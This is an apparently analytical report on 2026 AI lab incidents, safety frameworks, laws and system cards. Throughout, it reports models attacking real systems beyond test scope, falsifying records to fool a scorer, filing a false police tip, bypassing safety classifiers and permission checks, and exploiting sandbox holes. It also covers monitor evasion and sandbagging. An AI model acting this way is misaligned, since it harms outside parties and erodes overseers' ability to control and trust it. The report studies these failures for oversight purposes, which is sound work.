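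- A new protocol for misalignment will define which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.
- OpenAI will test alignment throughout a model's development, including in models that it never releases.
- New training rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents.

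The 30-minute rule would make the biggest difference to a decision like the one on 27 June. The on-call staff let that test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it, but staff who receive a severe alert now need a good reason to let a test continue. Whether the rule applies depends on how OpenAI rates the alert, and a scan of an internal network might still get a low rating. The new protocol should help because its triggers will include security signals and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI justifies the protocol by saying that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", which is close to the misclassification claim.

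OpenAI also created a test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym, a tendency that the original test did not measure. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. This is good news for customers, but it means that the company had been running its most capable models internally without some of the measures that were most effective at restraining them.

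OpenAI responded by diverting resources from the development of new models. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. Security and alignment both gained staff, so this episode doesn't support the claim that one displaces the other, at least after a crisis. It doesn't show how OpenAI divided its staff before the crisis.

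The blogger thezvi, who follows AI safety, welcomed the pause and the investment in safeguards, but complained that OpenAI still saw "a practical engineering problem". He wrote this before the August report came out with its chapter on alignment. The criticism still partly applies, because isolation, monitoring and rapid shutdown limit what a misaligned model can do but don't make it less misaligned. The changes to training are meant to reduce the misalignment, but OpenAI has yet to show that they work on behaviour unlike that seen in July.

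### Anthropic's second look at its own incidents

The label for Anthropic's incidents changed in a similar way. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test online. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the events closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

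Anthropic had changed its assessment by 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three incidents from July and a fourth found later. The company had first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also had internet access, which staff noticed while preparing material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

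In the most informative experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its target was real. If the configuration error was the whole explanation, the model should then have stopped. It still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic now describes the actions as "misaligned", but adds that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise and in some cases tried to end it. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

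Both labels were partly right, and each led to a different repair. Fixing the configuration would have protected the outside systems, but it would also have removed the only evidence that the model would attack a target it had reason to think was real. Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

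### The British institute's hacking test

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was also measuring hacking ability when its agents attacked real people in July. It was comparing two simulated networks, using 122 runs across seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's scope, across 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

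The first steps again followed the security routine. On 28 July, general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, three days after the behaviour began. The institute declared a security incident, and within about an hour it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day it cut off access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute's case was more obvious than the one OpenAI's on-call staff had faced on 27 June, because the institute's team quickly found malicious code on a public website. Even so, the institute's response shows that an organisation can call something a security incident and still stop the test at once.

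It also looked beyond that label much sooner. In its report of 4 August, a week after the alert, it described the case as the clearest it had seen of "risks around autonomy and deception" appearing without specific prompting, and promised an analysis from both a security and an alignment perspective. OpenAI (2026) published its own account the same day, under "Security", and emphasised the test's configuration and the models' growing abilities. That emphasis suited the two milder actions by its own model, but a reader of this account alone would learn little about the deception.

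The test's configuration only partly explains the agents' behavior. The institute had allowed internet access without telling the agents how they could use it, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the institute reports that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

UK AISI tightened its controls and monitoring first, and had resumed most evaluations three weeks before it published its alignment findings. OpenAI followed a similar order in early July, but UK AISI had prepared for the same behaviour to happen again. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The alignment work then exposed a possible weakness in the monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models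 which give invalid reasons for their actions could be harder to monitor. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning might accept the model's claim that the target is simulated.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, includes some cases unrelated to hacking tests. The company filed the report under "Alignment" and sorted Claude's behaviour into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House.

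Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip through a police form, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

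Nobody had attacked the model or set it a difficult goal, so this is closer to the false report about the forty invitations than to anything OpenAI's agents did in July. Security monitoring would have had trouble catching it, and the new classifier for escapes would probably have missed it, because the model had permission to visit websites and the form was open to the public.

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than its earlier incidents, in both alignment and security terms, and says they had minimal effect. This is a fair judgement of the harm but a weaker guide to the model's tendencies, since the false tip was harmless partly because of the police spam filter.

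Anthropic labelled the problem as one of alignment, but its immediate fix was containment. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The instructions for the website exercise had banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they had not banned submitting forms. Adding forms to that list would prevent another false tip in the same exercise, but it would not show whether the model would invent a witness account elsewhere.

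## Which tests lab safety frameworks and laws require

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had already attacked other organisations' systems when the companies had to work out what kind of problem they faced. Developers write safety frameworks partly to make such decisions earlier. In a framework, the developer names a risk domain, sets a threshold within it, provides a test for whether a model has reached it, and commits to some consequence if it has.

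OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons have all four parts. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help making a known weapon than the tools of 2021 did. Experts designed tests for five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. Once a model passes the threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and must tighten security around the weights. Deception and loss of control also appear in the main labs' frameworks, but usually with at least one of the four parts missing.

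### The risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main framework. The latest published version appears to be version 2, of 15 April 2025. It tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
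- Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

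The false report about the forty invitations is not severe enough to be covered by a framework for catastrophes. Deception by an agent that could sabotage its own oversight is more serious, and OpenAI puts it in a research category called "undermining safeguards". The other research categories are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for these risks, but does not promise to measure them before every release.

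The measurability criterion is sensible, because a threshold is not a real commitment unless a test can show when it has been crossed. But it also excludes the risks that testers understand least. OpenAI says it does not track autonomy and replication because the threat models are immature, and Microsoft's red team similarly listed deception among its field's open problems. These risks are left out more because they are hard to measure than because of a preference for security. OpenAI also does not track nuclear weapons, because outsiders cannot fully study them without classified information.

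OpenAI tests for the tracked capabilities from an attacker's point of view. The tests are meant to approximate everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model, so testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The results show the most a model can do but, like an attack success rate, show little about its ordinary behaviour.

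Misalignment enters the framework at the next stage, when OpenAI chooses safeguards. The company considers two ways a dangerous capability could lead to severe harm. A malicious user could exploit it, or a misaligned model could cause the harm autonomously. To guard against a misaligned model, OpenAI suggests five claims it could try to establish: that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously; that it applies human values in unfamiliar situations and shows few signs of deception or scheming; that it reliably follows instructions, even vague ones; that people and other AI systems oversee it well enough to stop any harm; or that the system's design denies it the access it would need to cause harm. OpenAI offers these as examples and doesn't require all of them, so it could rely on tight permissions without measuring how often the model deceives anyone.

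AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new version's attention to misalignment inside the company, which the previous version had covered in a single sentence. It still called the framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". Its main complaint was that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework commits the company to less than it appears to.

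### OpenAI's framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's main framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. It lists loss of control as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The blackmail in Anthropic's simulated companies was attempted extortion, so this definition covers that kind of behaviour if the harm could be large enough.

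OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can deceive or evade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Do sustained work at about an expert's level | Reliably evades many kinds of test and monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

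The tiers rank agents by ability, regardless of how often they use it. An agent that hides its actions once a year, but could do so undetectably whenever it chose, would rank above one that lies clumsily every day. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and ties no specific safeguard to any of them. Instead, it has a general rule that it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds what it considers acceptable.

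### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment clause

OpenAI's main framework has no threshold for misalignment. It requires safeguards against a misaligned model when the model reaches a threshold for one of the capabilities OpenAI tracks. Of the three tracked capabilities, only cybersecurity has safeguards against misalignment explicitly required at the High level. The framework doesn't explicitly require them for self-improvement at that level, although OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it could threaten human control.

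OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. The group said this broke California's law, which obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have.

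The framework's text gives some support to both sides. Its requirements for High cybersecurity include misalignment safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment" and don't mention autonomy. But the description of the risk, in the next column, warns that a model able to bypass monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's control of every other risk. The Midas Project's reading, that the safeguards are required with or without such autonomy, is more natural, since a reader would expect any condition on a requirement to appear in the requirement itself. OpenAI's reading would also make a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, a research category for which the framework sets no threshold and requires no test before release.

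This dispute mattered less than the accusation suggests. OpenAI accepts five claims as defences against a misaligned model, and one is that the model lacks autonomy. Even on the stricter reading, the company could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. It would have had to submit the evidence in a report to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which could have asked for more evidence. On OpenAI's reading, the same judgement meant that it did not have to submit the report.

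### Whether the July models were "Critical"

OpenAI's framework has a higher cybersecurity threshold, "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Some outside safety experts argued that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had shown this level of ability.

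The agents attacked a real company without being told to, which strongly supports the second condition. It is harder to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel, because the framework defines neither term. The break-in falls well short of showing the first condition, which requires success against many critical systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) maintained that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were only High. It doesn't name the research model responsible for most of the activity in July.

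The rating determines which safeguards the framework requires. For a High model, misalignment safeguards are compulsory only for large-scale use inside the company, and a hacking test may not count as such use. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which must hold against the model as well as against malicious people. A Critical rating before July would therefore have given the company a clear duty to contain the agents during the tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the misalignment monitors were off because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Frameworks that use capability to trigger misalignment safeguards generally have this weakness, because a developer that underestimates the capability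 also leaves out the safeguards.

OpenAI soon had to apply the Critical threshold to another model, Astra. On 7 August, before Astra's release, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. The company had concluded that it needed to guard against both attackers using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions on its own, and it built a new test for the second risk. A security threshold therefore led directly to a test for misalignment, which is evidence against the idea that security work crowds out misalignment testing. However, the threshold would not have prompted the same work on a model that was good at deceiving people but bad at hacking.

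The episode also exposed the lack of a standard for safeguards at the Critical level in Version 2 of the framework. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it needed "a broader approach" and promised a revision. It then released Astra under the existing framework. Who will do the revised testing is also in dispute. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

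### Google DeepMind's stealth threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, sets critical capability levels for three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google considers the manipulation level exploratory. For each level, the framework recommends how well a developer should protect the model's weights from theft.

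Google treats AI research and misalignment together, because a model that speeds up AI research could make many other risks harder to manage. One critical level applies when AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and another when a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google can use records of its own progress as evidence, since it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does to automate AI research.

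Google has added a level below these for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

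Google's rule comes closer to a loss-of-control test than anything in OpenAI's main framework, because it is triggered by a model's ability to escape oversight, regardless of its hacking skill. But the consequence of triggering it is weaker. Google may accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the necessary propensities, and it doesn't specify how to measure them. The rule also covers deployment but not "further development", so it might not apply to an internal hacking test like OpenAI's.

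### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on written arguments than on tests with a pass mark. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It has no separate threshold for hacking, which is odd because Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. One would also expect a hacking threshold if security dominated the framework.

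Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. It covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that is capable enough of subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects this to concern AI companies first, where a model could influence the training of its successors. Once a system reaches the threshold, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report describing the system's capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk.

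The misalignment case in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and whether the company's safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Red-team results can support or weaken such a case, but no single score decides it.

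A company assessing itself has an incentive to be lenient, but Anthropic's August report included unfavourable findings. Anthropic raised its risk rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cyber incidents (SC Media, 2026, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*). It therefore used evidence from security incidents to revise its estimate of what its models might do on their own. Anthropic also disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

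The consequences of crossing a threshold are less firm than before. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can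 be true, since the first is about a model and the second is about where the company's research is heading, which a red team that tested only the model would have missed. The policy's plan for this stage includes systematic alignment assessments, logs of all critical AI development work, and an outside review of the Risk Report.

### The requirements side by side

Other large developers' frameworks varied just as much when they first appeared. Microsoft's February 2025 framework tracked advanced autonomy as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Meta's framework from the same month covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Either company may have widened its list since. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework.

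The table compares the frameworks of the three labs whose provisions on misalignment are the most detailed. "Capability test" means that the developer must check whether the model has reached a defined level of capability.

| Domain | OpenAI, main framework | OpenAI, framework for regulators | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Capability test | Capability test | Capability test | Assessment against two thresholds |
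| Cyberattacks | Capability test | Capability test | Capability test | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Capability test | Part of loss of control | Capability test and records of Google's own progress | Estimate of the company's rate of progress |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Mainly monitoring after release | Capability test (exploratory) | No threshold |
| Misalignment and loss of control | No threshold; safeguards required at some levels of other capabilities | Capability tiers (mostly exploratory) | Capability test for stealth, then periodic risk assessments | Written case on capabilities, propensities and monitoring |

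None of these frameworks requires a developer to measure how often a model deceives ordinary users. Google and Anthropic both consider a model's propensities, and a high rate of false reports would be relevant evidence, but neither company sets a rate that would block a release.

### What the laws require on loss of control

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires signatories of its safety chapter to assess four risks, including loss of control. They must assess loss of control even if they find it hard to measure, whereas OpenAI's five criteria would allow a company to exclude it for that reason. The Code also lists model propensities, such as misalignment with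 human intent, among the sources of risk. Companies have considerable freedom to choose their tests, so two companies could run very different tests and both comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act works mainly through disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover models used only internally, including the risk that they get around oversight. The law counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among its catastrophic risks (quoted in Singhal, 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*), but doesn't prescribe a test for this.

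Developers in California also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count. These conditions are difficult to apply to OpenAI's July incident. Agents falsified records to fool a scorer, but the evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption may not cover this deception. But OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors relied on, which makes a greater risk of catastrophe harder to show.

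New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek up to $1 million for a violation, and under the AI Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether either authority has used its power over a failure to test for loss of control.

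Laws that hold companies to their safety commitments also give them a reason to make fewer. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a clause in OpenAI's main framework that links High hacking ability to misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's separate framework for regulators has no such clause, and the company describes its main framework as going beyond the law in places. If the same dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that it had at most broken a voluntary commitment. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in a separate document. There is an innocent explanation for keeping the documents separate, which is that laws define catastrophe differently from the labs and apply to models above a certain amount of computing power. But some of the most specific commitments on misalignment are still missing from the documents written for regulators.

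### Are these frameworks really about security?

Singhal argues that what these frameworks and laws call safety is closer to security. The argument uses an international engineering standard's definition of safety as freedom from risk that society would not tolerate. It takes its definition of security from computing, where the term means enforcing a policy that divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who use it, and is achieved when the remaining risk is tolerable. Security protects a boundary that the system's owner drew, and that work never ends against an adversary who adapts. Singhal gives the example of a gun in a locked safe, which is secure, while a society is safe from guns because of its laws, training and norms.

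Much in the frameworks fits this description. OpenAI writes its own thresholds, its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leadership can reject the group's advice. Google applies a scheme designed to stop thieves from stealing model weights to the risk that a model steals its own, and acknowledges that the scheme wasn't designed for this. Anthropic set a goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" and defined success as finding jailbreaks at least as well as its bounty hunters do. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal in October 2026 with an automated system aimed at its filters for biological weapons. OpenAI also drew on its agents' misalignment for a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, subtitled "Empowering cyber defenders".

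Other provisions fit the product-security framing badly. Several depend on factors well beyond the model. OpenAI's criteria start from deaths and economic damage, and the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in its framework for regulators follow California's law. Google considers whether rival models offer the same capability and how often people have misused it. Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how heavily people rely on a system. OpenAI's claim about human values fits badly for a different reason, because it concerns how a model behaves "without any instructions", where a safeguard has no explicit rule to enforce.

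Singhal can reply that the developer still decides how much evidence is enough. That is largely true of OpenAI and Google, but less true where Anthropic has to submit a Risk Report to an outside reviewer or where a European regulator can disagree with a company's assessment. But neither the reviewer nor the regulator can yet point to a level of loss-of-control risk that society has agreed to tolerate, so Singhal is right that the standard of safety is missing.

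Singhal also defines "security" much more broadly than product security does. Under this definition, a test for unprovoked deception is a security test, because the developer decides which behaviour is unauthorised. So even if the argument is correct, it doesn't show that the frameworks neglect risks without an attacker. Singhal's main complaint is almost the opposite, that the frameworks and laws attribute failures to the model alone and leave out the people who trained it, gave it goals and connected it to tools. In the case of the forty invitations, investigators following Singhal's approach would look at who rewarded the assistant for reporting success and who released it without checking its reports against the server's records.

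## What published test reports cover

A developer's framework sets out what it has promised to test, and its system cards show what it tested, or at least what it was willing to publish. Anthropic divides its cards finely enough for a reader to count the tests. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and hacking, while Mythos has fewer of these blocks and is only for vetted users.

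The count below covers the card's five chapters on risk. It includes every lowest-level heading that names something Anthropic tested, audited or monitored, and leaves out introductions, methods, discussions, overall judgements and one incident report. Each heading goes under the kind of risk a bad result would reveal, even if Anthropic grouped it differently. For example, a test of how well the model can run a covert influence campaign counts as a dangerous-capability test, although the card covers it in the same chapter as prompt injection.

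| Class | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Product security and abuse | 14 | Prompt injection against coding and browser agents, harmful requests, attempts to break the hacking safeguards |
| Dangerous capabilities | 13 | Biology trials with human participants, ExploitGym and other hacking tests, speeding up AI research |
| Deception and misalignment | 15 | Misleading users, cheating and lying during training, sandbagging |
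| Loss of control | 5 | Covert side tasks, cyberattacks outside the scope of a task, control over written reasoning |
| User wellbeing, bias and other | 8 | Self-harm, child safety, political even-handedness |

Product security and abuse accounts for about a quarter of the 55 headings. Some of the sorting is debatable. Factual hallucinations are under deception because they leave users with false beliefs, and one audit heading covers both harmful behaviour in general and cooperation with misuse. Moving factual hallucinations to the bottom row and the audit heading to the top would leave 13 headings for deception and 15 for product security, so the two classes would still be about the same size.

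The emphasis on misalignment is much stronger by page count. The alignment chapter takes up 49 pages and the part on prompt injection about nine. The table also leaves out more than 60 pages on misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report*.

Headings and page counts do not measure effort, and neither did Microsoft's count of operations. Page counts also depend on how much explanation a result needs. An attack success rate fits in a chart, but a judgement about whether a model meant to mislead someone may take several paragraphs and a transcript excerpt.

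The term "red teaming" appears in only one heading in the card's table of contents, "External red teaming", and that section is about prompt injection. Anthropic has many tests for misalignment but calls them other things, such as audits, monitoring and reviews of training data. A customer who asked only for the red-team results could therefore get a narrow product-security report, even though the company had tested much more widely.

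### Tests without an attacker

Anthropic's automated audit tests for almost exactly the fault in the case of the forty invitations. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, ignore explicit restrictions, or invent inputs. It did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall, but better than Mythos 5.

The model did worse when instructions from the company deploying it called for a lie. It complied more often than recent Claude models if it judged the harm to be low. An assistant built on it might therefore be more honest about rejected invitations by default, but less honest if its makers had told it to keep customers happy. A red team that tested only one of these situations would be misled about the other.

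Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is closer to ordinary work than an audit of invented situations. It found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

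The monitor may have missed some cases. In other tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had examined at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The low rate is reassuring about careless workarounds, which a model has no reason to hide, but much less reassuring about a model trying to avoid notice.

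Anthropic gave the next version, Mythos 5.2, a test closer to loss of control. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of the out-of-scope actions in the British institute's hacking test.

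Here Anthropic put a hole in the sandbox and watched whether the model used it. Security teams test sandboxes too, but they usually try to break one and report any hole they find. Anthropic's test measures the model's propensity to use a hole, so it would be pointless for a team that only wanted to know whether the sandbox was secure.

The fall from 39% is encouraging, while the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% probably means nothing. It is harder to know how far the improvement extends, because Anthropic had spent the months between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 investigating incidents of this kind. Training aimed at them could lower the score without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere, as the company found with blackmail. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts, cheema notes, Anthropic's analysis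 of the model's internals linked such awareness to a choice the model made.

Anthropic also reported that during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but put it in the alignment chapter, although it would have fitted just as well among the security findings. The sandbox still needed a patch, but the alignment chapter was a sensible place for the incident because earlier that summer, OpenAI had treated a similar escape as a compromised server.

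### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities usually assume a user who wants help and doesn't have to break anything to get it. In one biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a difficult problem. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. According to Anthropic's card, as quoted in the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model.

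Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited barely relevant papers. Participants can believe a model helped them enormously and still end up with a plan that wouldn't work, so the feasibility score is probably the better measure of danger.

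Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that Anthropic should specify what result would have crossed the threshold. The complaint is reasonable for a capability that is fairly easy to measure, and it would apply more strongly to deception, for which the labs' frameworks set no rate that would block a release.

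A company can present the same ability as a danger in some of its publications and as a selling point in others. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, compared with 81.3%, or about 150 fewer, for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Pogorelec reports the result as good news for defenders, and Anthropic sells a product that uses Mythos 5.2 to scan customers' code. Attackers could use the same skill, so Fable's safeguards block requests such as writing exploits.

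Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that its safeguards were as robust as before. The drop alone can't show that the safeguards are as robust, because more lenient classifiers would also block fewer requests. To tell the difference, testers have to measure how many harmful requests get through as well as how many harmless ones are blocked.

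Results can also differ within product security. Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests run without the extra safeguards that protect the finished product. The model resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 in every evaluation in the card, but it refused malicious requests from its own users at the lowest rate of the models compared. A single security score would have hidden this difference between attacks by outsiders and misuse by users.

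### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its alignment chapter six days later. In the revision, OpenAI explains which tests it had built after training the model, and how a honeypot test relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. A honeypot gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Security teams use the same word for a decoy computer that attracts intruders, so this is another security idea that works well for testing misalignment.

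A test that OpenAI built after training is better evidence of good behaviour than one the model could have trained on. OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to reassure the public.

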